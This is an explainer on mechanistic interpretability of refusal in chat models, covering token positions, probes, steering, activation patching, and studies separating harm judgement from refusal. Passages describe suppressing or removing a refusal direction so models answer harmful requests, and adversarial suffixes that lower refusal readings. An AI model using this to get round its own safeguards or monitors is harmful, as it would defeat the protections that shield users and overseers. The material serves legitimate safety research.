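# Where in the computation a language model decides to refuse

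## What happens between a request and a refusal

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for every word or word-piece in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Developers turn such a network into a chat model by training it further to answer requests and to decline some of them, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. In a refusal, the model produces a short apology or explanation instead of the help. The text of a refusal reveals little about where in the computation the outcome was determined. It could have been while the model processed the user's words, at the fixed markers between request and answer, or after the answer had begun. The location matters because a monitor that reads the model's internal numbers has to read them where the relevant signal exists, and a defence at one point does nothing about what happens later in the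 computation.

Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies this question, examines a model's internal numbers and parameters as well as its outputs (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). This requires access to the parameters, so researchers mostly use open-weight models, whose developers publish them. The example here follows the format of Llama 3, a commonly used family of models that Meta released in 2024.

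### One request as a sequence of tokens

When a user types "Write a phishing email", chat software wraps the sentence in a template, a set of fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. It then splits the whole text into tokens, the units that the network processes. The sequence below treats each word as one token, though a real tokenizer might split "phishing".

| Position | Token | Part of the sequence |
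|---|---|---|
| 1 | start-of-text marker | opening markers |
| 2 | header-opening marker | opening markers |
| 3 | "user" | opening markers |
| 4 | header-closing marker | opening markers |
| 5 | blank line | opening markers |
| 6 | "Write" | instruction |
| 7 | "a" | instruction |
| 8 | "phishing" | instruction |
| 9 | "email" | instruction (last token) |
| 10 | end-of-turn marker | template |
| 11 | header-opening marker | template |
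| 12 | "assistant" | template |
| 13 | header-closing marker | template |
| 14 | blank line | template (last token) |
| 15 | "I" | answer (first token) |
| 16 | "cannot" | answer |

According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the blank lines are part of the format, and a prompt always ends with the header that marks the start of the assistant's turn. The model then generates the answer and ends it with an end-of-turn marker. Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation keeps the same conversation format. Developers often put a system message, which contains their standing instructions to the model, before the user's turn. This message adds context and shifts the numbering but doesn't change the order.

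Positions 6 to 9 are the instruction tokens, and positions 10 to 14 are the template tokens. The opening markers are also part of the template, but they come before the request and so carry no information from it. For that reason, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) exclude them from the "template region" in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*. Two positions recur throughout the research: "email", the last instruction token, and the blank line at position 14, the last template token. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) measure at these two positions in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*.

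### Layers, hidden states and attention

Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, which is the same every time that token occurs. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters and 80 in the one with seventy billion. Every layer adds something to the vector at every position. The vector for one token after one layer is its hidden state, and the literature also calls it the residual stream at that point, because each layer adds to a running total and does not start afresh. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer's work as

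$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

where $x_i^{(l)}$ is the state of token $i$ as it enters layer $l$. The attention step compares a "query" vector computed at position $i$ with "key" vectors computed at positions 1 to $i$, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and adds a mixture of "value" vectors from those positions in those proportions. A layer contains many such comparisons in parallel, the attention heads. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms each position's vector on its own.

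Attention is therefore the only way information moves from one position to another. The template's word "assistant", at position 12, starts as the same vector in every conversation, so if its state differs between "Write a phishing email" and "Write a birthday email", attention has carried the difference there.

After the last layer, the network converts the state at position 14 into one number per vocabulary item, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The system draws a token from these probabilities or takes the most probable one (greedy decoding). If it draws "I", that token becomes position 15, passes through all the layers, and yields the probabilities for position 16. The model processes the whole input at once, in the prompt pass, and then proceeds one token at a time.

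### Why later tokens cannot change earlier states

The subscript $1{:}i$ in the equation represents the causal mask, which prevents attention at position $i$ from using anything after $i$. A token's hidden states therefore depend only on that token and the ones before it, in every layer. This follows by induction over the layers. Each state entering the first layer depends only on its own token. If every state entering layer $l$ depends only on tokens up to its own position, then so does every state leaving it, because layer $l$ computes the new state at $i$ from the states at 1 to $i$.

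Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* explains that a processed token's representation never changes when later tokens are added, so software can store the keys and values already computed and reuse them for each new token.

Text that comes after "email" cannot change the hidden states there. This applies to the template, the model's own answer, and a forced opening, which is answer text that someone places from position 15 onward before the model generates anything. Later text can affect a refusal only by creating new positions, whose states may draw on the earlier ones heavily or hardly at all. Text placed *before* the request can change every state in the instruction. Text that a user appends to the request leaves the states at "email" unchanged, but "email" is then no longer the last instruction token, so a measurement at the new last token reads different hidden states.

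The mask also limits how early a model could detect a harmful request. "Write a phishing email" and "Write a phishing quiz for new staff" share their first three words, so the states at positions 6 to 8 are identical for both requests in all 32 layers. At "phishing", the states can indicate at most that the request may well turn out to be harmful.

### Three places and a depth

A model could decide to refuse at the instruction tokens, as the harmful content accumulates, or at the template tokens, where it gets no new words from the user and can only process what is already there. It could also decide during generation. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, argue that a model that answers at once has to choose at the boundary between prompt and response, while a model that first writes a chain of thought (intermediate reasoning text) could choose at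 the start of that text, anywhere inside it, or when it moves on to the answer. For models that answer at once, this is a good first approximation but too strict if taken literally, because "I" can continue as "I cannot help with that" or as "I can draft one for you", and nothing in the architecture prevents a model from starting to comply and then breaking off.

Each position has a state after every layer, so the prompt pass over 14 tokens and 32 layers produces 448 states after the embeddings. Researchers can test any of them for the decision. "Early" can therefore mean an early token or an early layer, and the two interact, because attention in layer 20 uses the states that enter layer 20. If an assessment of harm forms at "email" only in layer 28, the template tokens can use it only in layers 29 to 32. What the last layer adds at "email" reaches no other position. It only feeds a prediction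 of the token after "email", which the system discards because that token is already known.

### Three meanings of "decided"

Researchers who ask where a model decides do not always ask the same thing, and some apparent disagreements come from that.

A decision is *readable* at a state if a classifier, given only that state, can predict whether the model will refuse. It is *causal* there if changing the state changes whether the model refuses. It is *settled* at a point in the text if nearly all continuations sampled from that point end the same way.

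A refusal can become readable, causal and settled at different positions, as in this invented example. A model refuses the phishing request in 70 of 100 runs. A classifier that reads the state at "email" (position 9) after layer 20 correctly predicts the more frequent outcome for nine requests in ten, including this one. When an experimenter replaces that state with the one from "Write a birthday email", the model still refuses 70 times in 100, because attention in lower layers had already copied the relevant information to later positions. The same replacement at position 14 reduces refusals to 5 in 100. The outcome is still not fixed at position 14, since the model does not refuse in 30 of 100 runs without any intervention. When the response begins with "I", the model refuses 80 times in 100, and when it begins with "I cannot", 99 times. The refusal is therefore readable at position 9,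 causal at position 14 and settled at position 16, and calling any one of these the place of decision would be only partly correct.

A state may also matter a great deal to the outcome even when a simple classifier recovers little from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes this pattern and its converse in image models. A judgement that the outcome is "settled" is limited by how many continuations one draws. If ten out of ten refuse, the true rate of compliance could still be as high as about one in four, by the usual 95 per cent standard. If a hundred out of a hundred refuse, that upper limit falls to about 3 per cent.

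### Probes, steering and patching, with two numbers

Real hidden states have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show how the methods work. In this invented example, the state at position 14 in some middle layer is (6, 3) and (4, 3) for two harmful requests, which the model refuses, and (0, 1) and (2, 1) for two harmless ones, which it answers. The rest of the network uses only the second number, $y$, and refuses with log-odds $2y - 4$. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of refusing to the chance of not refusing, so zero means an even chance.) The harmful requests therefore have log-odds of +2, or an 88 per cent chance of refusal, and the harmless ones have log-odds of −2, or a 12 per cent chance. An experimenter would not have this formula, but here we can use it to check what the methods recover.

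**Difference of means.** The harmful states average (5, 3) and the harmless ones (1, 1). Subtracting gives the direction $r = (4, 2)$, which points from the average harmless state to the average harmful one. Researchers generally call such a vector a refusal direction if they compute it at the template tokens, and a harmfulness direction if they compute it at the end of the instruction. We can't distinguish the two with the data in this example, because the model refused every harmful request and answered every harmless one.

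**Probes.** A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from a hidden state. It multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. An algorithm normally fits the weights to labelled examples, but the entries of $r$ can also serve as the weights. The score is then $4x + 2y$. The midpoint between the two averages, (3, 2), scores 16, which becomes the threshold. The harmful states score 30 and 22, and the harmless ones 10 and 2. The probe classifies all four correctly, and it separates them mostly by $x$, which the rest of the network doesn't use.

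A probe can establish that information is present in a form that a simple rule can extract, but Barez and colleagues warn against concluding more. The probe may have picked up something that merely accompanies the property, such as the vocabulary of crime when the label was harm. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and see how much of its accuracy remains. A failed probe does not prove that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form too complicated for the probe to extract. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) argue in *Decodability is Not Causality* that a probe's weights cannot establish whether the model uses the information, and that finding out requires an intervention.

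**Steering** means adding a multiple of a direction to the hidden state during a run, $h' = h + \alpha r$, and observing how the output changes. Adding $r$ once to the harmless state (2, 1) gives (6, 3) and raises the chance of refusal from 12 to 88 per cent. Adding half of $r$ gives (4, 2) and a 50 per cent chance. This is causal evidence that something along $r$ affects refusal, but it doesn't show that all of $r$ does. Adding only the first component of $r$ gives (6, 1), which the probe scores 26 and classifies as harmful, yet the chance of refusal stays at 12 per cent. Adding only the second component gives (2, 3), which the probe scores 14 and classifies as harmless, yet the chance of refusal rises to 88 per cent.

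Steering can also produce states the model would never reach by itself. For example, adding $5r$ to (2, 1) gives (22, 11). In a real network, the output may degenerate after such a large push, or change through a mechanism that plays no part in ordinary refusals. Even when one direction works, others may work too.

In **activation patching**, the experimenter replaces a state in one run with the state recorded at the same place in another, so the new value is one the model actually produces. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The experimenter chooses two prompts that differ in one respect, runs one and saves its internal states, then runs the other with a chosen state overwritten by the saved one, and compares the outputs. "Write a phishing email" and "Write a birthday email" work well as a pair because they differ by one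 word and have the same length, so their positions line up. The patch measures only the effect of that difference, not of anything the prompts share. Replacing the state (2, 1) in the harmless run with (4, 3) from a harmful run raises the log-odds of refusal from −2 to +2. Researchers call the change in the measure, here 4, the indirect effect of that state.

Transferring a state from a refused request into the run of an answered one tests whether that state is *sufficient* to cause a refusal, while the reverse transfer tests whether the original state was *necessary* for it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric. Suppose "email" and position 14 each carry a signal and either one is enough for refusal. Then transferring either into the harmless run produces a refusal, but replacing just one in the harmful run changes nothing, because the other still causes the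 refusal. If refusal requires both signals, replacing either one in the harmful run prevents it, but transferring just one into the harmless run does not produce it. Real networks also have backup components, which become active when an experimenter disrupts the usual ones and so make the usual ones look less important than they are.

The first answer token depends directly only on the final state at position 14, the last template token. Transferring that state from the donor run therefore reproduces the donor's first-token probabilities exactly, whatever mechanism produced them and wherever it sits. Because the architecture guarantees this, a large effect at position 14 in the top layers doesn't help locate the mechanism. Comparisons in lower layers are informative because they can show in which layer the effect moves from the instruction to the template.

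### How to score a refusal

Every one of these experiments needs a measure of refusal, and the three in common use can disagree about the same answer.

Phrase matching takes the least compute of the tests for refusal in finished answers. Arditi and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if any of twelve phrases, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot", appears anywhere in it. This mostly catches stock refusals. It also counts an answer that opens with "I cannot" and then supplies what the user wanted as a refusal, and it treats a polite correction of a false premise as compliance if none of the phrases appear.

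A judge model is a second language model that grades the answer. Arditi and colleagues pair their phrase list with Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta that labels answers safe or unsafe. A safe label doesn't always mean the model refused, because a nonsense answer to a dangerous request is also safe. StrongREJECT, the evaluator that Yamaguchi and colleagues use, gives a grade between 0 and 1 that combines whether the model refused with how specific and convincing the answer is. Its input includes the request and the final answer but not the reasoning in between.

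First-token scores require no finished answer at all. Many models open their refusals with the same few tokens, and for Llama 3 Arditi and colleagues use a single one, the "I" of "I cannot". If $P$ is the total probability of such tokens at position 15, the score is the log-odds

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P}$$

so that a probability of 88 per cent for "I" gives about +2. One prompt pass is enough, which makes the score practical for experiments that try thousands of interventions. Its weakness is plain from the example: "I can draft one for you" begins with "I" as well, and a refusal that begins with "Unfortunately" escapes it. In a model that reasons first, the token after the template opens the chain of thought and is no part of the answer.

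Log-odds are also better than raw probabilities for comparing interventions. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a refusal rate of 12 per cent to 50, but raises 88 per cent only to 98, so in raw probabilities the same push looks nearly four times as strong in the first case. This is a main reason Heimersheim and Nanda prefer measures that are roughly linear in the logits. Yes-or-no scores are even worse for exploratory work, because they don't change until an effect crosses a threshold, and then whichever component pushed it across appears responsible for the whole effect.

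How an experiment measures refusal affects where it can locate the decision. A first-token score depends only on the output at position 14, so it cannot detect a decision made later in the answer. Phrase lists and judges cover the whole answer, but if an intervention reduces the output to gibberish, a phrase list counts it as compliance and a judge counts it as safe behaviour, even though neither result reflects a decision by the model.

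## What probes read from the hidden states, token by token

Probes can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones using a model's hidden states, even if the model never had safety training. This works in most layers and before the model generates any text. It is harder to tell how much of this signal comes from harmfulness rather than the wording of the test prompts.

### Harm in models without safety training

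In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) probed twelve small models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families. Each family included a base model without chat training, an instruction-tuned model with it, and a variant of the tuned model from which outside developers had removed the refusal direction. Base models have no chat template, so all twelve received the request without one. For each entry of the hidden state, Llorente-Saguer took the largest value across all tokens, which reduces a prompt of any length to one vector. The probe was one direction per model, fitted on 100 harmful commands from AdvBench and 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca.

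The main measure is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). It averaged 0.982 across the twelve models. It ranged from 0.970 to 0.987 on the four base models, and removing refusal never lowered it by more than 0.007 on a tuned model. But AUROC overstates how well such probes would work in use. With the threshold set to flag only 1 per cent of harmless prompts, the probe caught 80 per cent of the harmful ones on average.

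Nobody had trained the base models to refuse, so safety training can't have created the separation in their hidden states. In three families, the base model's direction also worked on the tuned model, with a loss of at most 0.010 in AUROC. In Gemma-3, however, the direction turned by 73 degrees, and the base model's direction caught only 18 per cent of harmful prompts in the tuned model, compared with 75 per cent for a newly fitted one. Safety training can evidently move a signal it didn't create. The refusal-removed variants descend from safety-trained models, so they can't show where the signal came from, but they do show that the probe isn't merely detecting an upcoming refusal.

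Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, followed OLMo-3-7B, a model whose developer publishes intermediate versions, through training. The directions that separate moral from neutral texts settled early. Their cosine similarity with their form at the end of pretraining (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular) was already 0.869 at step 1,000 and rose to 0.999. The first stage of post-training turned them by about 40 degrees, and later stages left them there. The refusal direction has a similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the base model. On this evidence, refusal is mostly built in post-training, while what the model uses to judge a request comes mostly from pretraining, although the moral directions cover more than whether a request is harmful.

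### The signal across layers

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) measured how the harm signal changes with depth in four models of seven to eight billion parameters. It fitted a harm direction in each layer and took the direction's cosine with the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Each direction was the difference between the mean states for harmful and harmless prompts, adjusted for variation within each class. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine for harmful prompts stayed near zero up to about layer 8, rose steadily through the middle layers and ended at 0.4 or more. For harmless prompts, it stayed flat or fluctuated around zero. The layer where the signal first became strong depended on the kind of harm, and was around layer 7 for jailbreaks and layer 19 for social stereotypes.

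In Llorente-Saguer's layer profiles, by contrast, AUROC exceeded 0.92 from the early layers onward in three of the four families, with no gradual rise. The two results are compatible, because a small signal can separate two classes as well as a large one if the scores also vary less. Suppose that harmless prompts average 0 in both layer 5 and layer 30, while harmful prompts average 0.02 in layer 5 and 0.4 in layer 30, and that the standard deviation in each class is 0.005 in layer 5 and 0.14 in layer 30. If the scores follow normal distributions, AUROC is about 0.998 in layer 5 and 0.98 in layer 30, although the signal is twenty times larger in layer 30. A rising curve therefore doesn't show that the early layers lack the information.

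In the fourth family, Qwen2.5, the opposite error would be to conclude from the linear probes that the signal disappears in the middle of the network. Those probes fell below 0.80 between layers 2 and 20 of 24, but a probe that scored angles instead of projections stayed above 0.95 in the same layers.

There is some evidence that later layers carry more information. *HERALD* (2026), Mohammad and Bayazıt's slides on the same work, reports F1, a score up to 100 that penalises both missed harmful prompts and false alarms. On Llama, a classifier using only the first ten layers scored 80.4, and one using only the layers from 22 on scored 84.9. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) also reports clearer separation in deeper layers. But when Mohammad and Bayazıt replaced the fitted harm directions with random ones, their classifier still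 scored 77.2, against 86.3 for the full method, so most of the score doesn't depend on having found a harm direction.

Their explanation for jailbreaks is also doubtful. They argue that the steady rise occurs because the intent of such prompts is hidden at first and revealed step by step. This confuses tokens with layers, since all the measurements come from the last token, where even the first layer can draw on the whole prompt. Gradual disclosure in the text is therefore no reason to expect a gradual rise with depth. Many jailbreak prompts have an elaborate style that shallow layers could detect, which would explain an onset at layer 7 at least as well.

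### From the request to the first word of the answer

Within a request, probes tend to give the highest scores to words that obviously suggest harm. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), probes applied to each token of a prompt about employment scams scored scam-related keywords and manipulative phrases highest. The probes could be detecting harm or just scam vocabulary, since either would produce this pattern.

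On Llama, Mohammad and Bayazıt's classifier scored 80.6 with the first token's hidden states, 84.1 with an average over tokens, and 86.3 with the last token's. Because the causal mask keeps the first token from attending to later ones, the 80.6 must come from differences in how harmful and harmless prompts in the data begin, or from what the classifier would score with no information about the request.

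In Llorente-Saguer's data on the four tuned models, a probe at the last token of the bare request caught 69 per cent of harmful prompts at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. With the chat template in place and the probe at the last template token, it caught 91 per cent. The template adds no words from the user, so the improvement must come from further processing of the request or from the opening markers changing how the model processes it.

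Probes fitted on the request and on the template also find different directions. At the same layer and on the same chat-formatted prompts, the direction fitted on the largest values across the request lay about 73 degrees from the one fitted at the last template token. Removing the template direction from the states changed the AUROC for detection across the request by at most 0.02. Llorente-Saguer concludes that the direction a probe finds is specific to how the states are extracted and may not be the feature the model uses.

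One token later, probes are used to predict whether the model will refuse rather than whether the request is harmful. *Investigating Alignment Signals in Initial Token Representations*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that a logistic-regression probe on the state at the first answer token predicted refusal with 93.1 per cent accuracy. In reasoning models, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora obtained an AUROC of at least 0.85 from the first reasoning token in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*.

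Refusal is easier to predict at the first answer token than at earlier positions. If a model refuses "Write a phishing email" in 70 of 100 runs, its hidden states up to position 14 are the same in every run, so a probe there makes the same prediction each time and can be right in at most 70. At position 15 the state includes the first sampled word, so a probe can do better just by detecting whether that word is "I" or "Subject". The fair baseline for the 93.1 per cent is therefore a lookup table that predicts the outcome from the first word.

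### Concern during reading, refusal during the answer

Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, used text descriptions instead of a probe's score. Their tool is a pair of models trained together, one to describe a hidden state in words and the other to rebuild the state from the description alone. They applied it at layer 41 of 62 in Gemma-3-27B, to every token of 20 unsafe medical requests (such as fabricating trial data) and 20 harmless clinical questions. A separate language model, which never saw the requests, labelled each description as neutral, a safety concern or an explicit refusal.

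Gemma refused 14 of the unsafe requests and complied with 6. Descriptions from the reading stage contained a safety concern for 11 of the 14 refused requests and for none of the 20 harmless ones. The concern also appeared for the unsafe requests that Gemma fulfilled, so it indicated that a request was sensitive but did not predict whether Gemma would refuse. Explicit refusal appeared during reading for 5 of the 14 refused requests. During the answer, it appeared for all 14 and for none of the 6 that Gemma fulfilled. Hauke and colleagues infer that Gemma commits to refusing during generation.

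The sample is too small to support that inference. Fisher's exact test comparing refusal language during reading between refused and fulfilled requests gave p = 0.26, which is consistent with counts of 5 of 14 refused requests and 0 of 6 fulfilled ones. With so few requests, the test would usually miss a real difference of that size. At 95 per cent confidence, 5 of 14 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 13 to 65 per cent, and 0 of 6 with a rate as high as 39 per cent. Refusal might therefore already be readable during the prompt pass for a large share of refused requests. The zero false alarms are compatible with a true rate of up to 14 per cent, and the paper itself predicts more alarms on harmless but sensitive medical material.

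The study's design also limits what we can conclude from the timing. Gemma always took the most probable token, so the prompt alone determined the whole answer. The timing shows only when this particular tool can first read refusal, and a probe trained to predict refusal might detect it earlier. The analysis treats the input as one block, so it can't separate the instruction tokens from the template tokens. As the authors acknowledge, the descriptions may reflect the describing model's prior knowledge rather than what the hidden state contains.

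### Wording as a rival explanation

All of these readings depend on the prompts used, and collections of harmful and harmless prompts differ in more than harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last token's state in the last layer and tested them on prompts from other collections. One probe on Llama-3.1-8B, trained to separate harmful prompts in ForbiddenQuestions from harmless ones in Alpaca, was 99.4 per cent accurate on held-out prompts from the same two sources. But it flagged only 7.5 per cent of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 15.2 per cent of those in AdvBench. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 0.5 and 0.4 per cent.

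Failures this complete suggest that the probes learned to tell questions from commands. The harmful training examples were questions and the harmless ones were mostly commands, so a probe that learned this shortcut would label most of AdvBench, which consists of commands, as harmless. Llorente-Saguer's probes did transfer to HarmBench, with an average AUROC of 0.961, but their training data included commands in both classes. AUROC also doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can stay high when every score shifts and a fixed threshold stops working.

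Wang and colleagues then ran three tests of whether the probes relied on surface cues. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, reached 84 to 100 per cent accuracy on the same collections. They also had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones with the same structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The Llama probe classified only 20.6 per cent of the rewritten AdvBench prompts as harmless. After a further paraphrase that kept the harmless meaning, the figure rose to 96.0 per cent. On the safe part of XSTest, which contains harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", probes wrongly classified 40 to 80 per cent of prompts as harmful.

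These experiments show that probes trained on such data don't isolate harm. They leave open whether the hidden states contain information about harm, because a probe can fit either harm or phrasing when the two coincide in the training data. The recovery after paraphrasing is the weakest result, since text rewritten by GPT-4o may have its own style that a probe can use.

A more drastic test is to fit harm directions to a network that has barely been trained. Maruyama and Pace's *harmfulness directions in olmo* fitted them to 39 versions of OLMo 3 from across its training. It is an exploratory post that LessWrong automatically rejected under its rule against AI-assisted writing. AUROC was already about 0.9 near initialisation, when the weights are essentially random, because random weights still turn different words into different vectors. When a language model reworded the test prompts without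 changing their meaning, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, and they became reliably high only in the post-trained versions.

A high AUROC in a base model is evidence that pretraining taught it something about harm only if an untrained copy of the network scores clearly lower on the same prompts. Llorente-Saguer's baselines include random directions, which scored between 0.54 and 0.74, but neither an untrained network nor a word-count classifier. Average AUROC never fell below 0.975 on XSTest, which suggests that the probes do more than detect alarming words. However, the probes separated all three harmful collections more easily from XSTest than from Alpaca, even though XSTest was designed to be harder. Prompt length may be part of the reason, because XSTest contains many short questions and the largest value over a prompt's tokens depends partly on the prompt's length.

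### The token that ends the instruction

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found a confound at the last instruction token, where Zhao and colleagues report that requests cluster by harmfulness. They studied 75 one-billion-parameter models, three pretrained on each of 25 corpora, all with the same safety training afterwards. In each model they computed a harm direction at that token in layer 13 of 16 and measured how far each prompt's state lay along it. They then asked how much of the variation in these readings they could predict from the token's identity alone.

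In 71 of the 75 runs, the last instruction token explained 97 to 99 per cent of the "harm" reading. The reading in those models showed little more than whether a prompt ended in a question mark, a full stop or some particular word. This is probably because 84 per cent of the harmful prompts used to define the direction ended in a word, against 19 per cent of the harmless ones. In the other four runs, the last token explained only 3 to 5 per cent, and it is unknown what the direction tracked. The refusal direction's readings at the last template token depended less on the last instruction token, which explained 19 to 57 per cent of them.

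The models were small and the direction came from one set of prompts, so the result may not hold for other harm directions. The hazard is general, though. Llorente-Saguer's copy of the data had the opposite imbalance, with every AdvBench prompt ending in punctuation and almost no Alpaca prompt doing so. A classifier that used only the final character reached an AUROC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer removed final punctuation before fitting anything.

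### Controls for wording

Stripping punctuation handles one known cue. Chang and colleagues corrected for the last token more broadly by subtracting from each reading the average for prompts ending in the same token. In the 21 corpora where the last token had explained everything, the corrected harm readings of different pretraining runs still correlated at 0.74, so the runs shared some signal beyond the token's average effect.

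Another approach removes word cues from the data before any experiment. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) started with 161,430 harmful jailbreak prompts and repeatedly kept the half that a word-based classifier was worst at distinguishing from harmless prompts of the same style. Further filtering left 13,527. A probe that succeeds on these prompts has to use something other than word frequencies, though it could still use word order or overall structure.

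Reblitz-Richardson built pairs of harmful and harmless requests with closely matched wording, such as "Write a phishing email" and "Write a birthday email". Both end in "email", so the final word can't explain a difference between the hidden states at that token. But only the harmful request contains an alarming word, so the pair still doesn't separate harm from vocabulary. Separating them requires requests that vary in harm and vocabulary independently.

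| | Alarming word | No alarming word |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | "Write a phishing email" (9) | "Write an email that tricks a customer into revealing her password" (5) |
| Harmless | "Write a phishing quiz for new staff" (6) | "Write a birthday email" (2) |

Harm raises the score by 3 between prompts in the same column, which share a vocabulary, and the alarming word raises it by 4 within each row. A study that used only the top-left and bottom-right prompts would find a gap of 7 and attribute it to harm, even though more than half of it comes from vocabulary.

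### Harm and refusal in one probe

The same problem arises between harm and refusal, even when wording is perfectly controlled, because most studies contrast harmful requests that the model refused with harmless ones that it answered. The table uses the two-number states from the earlier example, where the second number, $y$, drives refusal. In this version, the first number, $x$, represents harm. The table adds the two combinations those studies leave out, harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused, and applies two probes. Probe A, from the earlier example, has score $4x + 2y$ and threshold 16. Probe B uses only $y$, with threshold 2.

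| Request | Outcome | Average state | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | refused | (5, 3) | 26, above | 3, above |
| Harmful | answered | (5, 1) | 22, above | 1, below |
| Harmless | refused | (1, 3) | 10, below | 3, above |
| Harmless | answered | (1, 1) | 6, below | 1, below |

Both probes are perfectly accurate on the first and last rows, the only ones in the training data, so no amount of similar data would distinguish them. The middle rows show that probe A detects harm and probe B detects refusal. An experimenter who had labelled probe A a refusal detector would be wrong about both middle rows.

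With all four averages, we can separate the two directions by subtraction. Among answered requests, subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives (4, 0), a harm direction. Among harmless requests, subtracting the answered average from the refused one gives (0, 2), a refusal direction. Their sum, (4, 2), is the difference of means that researchers usually compute and call either a harm direction or a refusal direction.

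Harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses are both hard to collect. Llorente-Saguer's refusal-removed models provide harmful requests without the usual refusals, so the probe's high scores on them are good evidence that it doesn't depend on refusal. The six requests that Gemma fulfilled in the medical study are also of this kind. Jailbreaks would add many more, but they wrap the request in long, distinctive text. Harmless requests that a model refuses usually contain alarming words, so comparing them with ordinary answered requests again mixes refusal with vocabulary unless the experimenter matches the words.

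## Steering experiments that separate judging harm from refusing

Arditi and colleagues ran the best-known steering experiment on refusal, using 13 open-weight chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They compared only harmful and harmless instructions, so the experiment couldn't separate judging harm from refusing. They computed the difference in mean activations between the two groups at every layer and template token, then kept the direction that changed refusal most while changing other behaviour least. Strengthening that direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and suppressing it made them answer harmful ones.

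The two groups differed in harm, but the selection favoured directions that affect refusal, so the result doesn't establish what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for what it does and allowed that it might represent "harm" or "danger". Zhao and colleagues point out that other researchers often treated it as the model's representation of harm anyway and used it to predict whether a request was harmful.

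One published example shows how hard it is to distinguish judging harm from refusing by the answer alone. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous". Adding the direction may have changed the model's assessment of yoga, or it may have produced only the opening words of a refusal, after which a safety warning was the most likely continuation.

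Two earlier findings suggested that models might represent harm and refusal separately. In Qwen 1.8B, an adversarial suffix (optimised nonsense text that gets a harmful request answered) lowered the reading along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests. Another team had already found that such suffixes hardly altered a model's representation of harm.

### Four groups of requests

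Zhao and colleagues tested this idea on requests without jailbreaks, in chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. Harmful requests that the model refused formed one reference cluster, and harmless requests that it answered formed the other. The model's mistakes were harmful requests that it answered and harmless ones that it refused. These cases were informative because the harmfulness of the request matched one cluster and the outcome matched the other.

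For a hidden state $h$, the comparison amounts to

$$s(h) = \cos(h, c_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, c_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

where each $c$ is the centre of a reference cluster at the same token and layer. A state with cosines of 0.62 and 0.50 scores +0.12, so it lies nearer the refused harmful requests. The table shows the results, with invented requests as illustrations.

| Request | Outcome | Nearer cluster at the last instruction token | Nearer cluster at the last template token |
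|---|---|---|---|
| "Write a phishing email" | refused | reference: refused harmful | reference: refused harmful |
| "Write a birthday email" | answered | reference: answered harmless | reference: answered harmless |
| "Write an email that tricks a customer into revealing her password" | answered | refused harmful | answered harmless |
| "Write a phishing quiz for new staff" | refused | answered harmless | refused harmful |

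The mistakes grouped with requests of the same harmfulness at the last instruction token, but with requests that had the same outcome at the last template token. Zhao and colleagues also checked the other template tokens and the tokens just before the template. The last instruction token was the only one where both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in every model.

The wrongly refused requests are evidence that the clustering reflects more than vocabulary. Such requests usually contain alarming words, yet their states at the last instruction token lay nearer the harmless cluster. The clustering could still reflect the final token itself, however, if harmful and harmless requests tended to end in different tokens.

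Zhao and colleagues raise a different objection to their own result at the template. The states there might still represent harm, with the model misjudging some requests. If the model wrongly judged the password email harmless, the email's state would fall among those of the harmless requests, and the model would answer it. Clustering can't exclude this, because a wrong judgement of harm would look the same at that token as a correct judgement followed by the wrong action.

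### Fine-tuning that changes the behaviour

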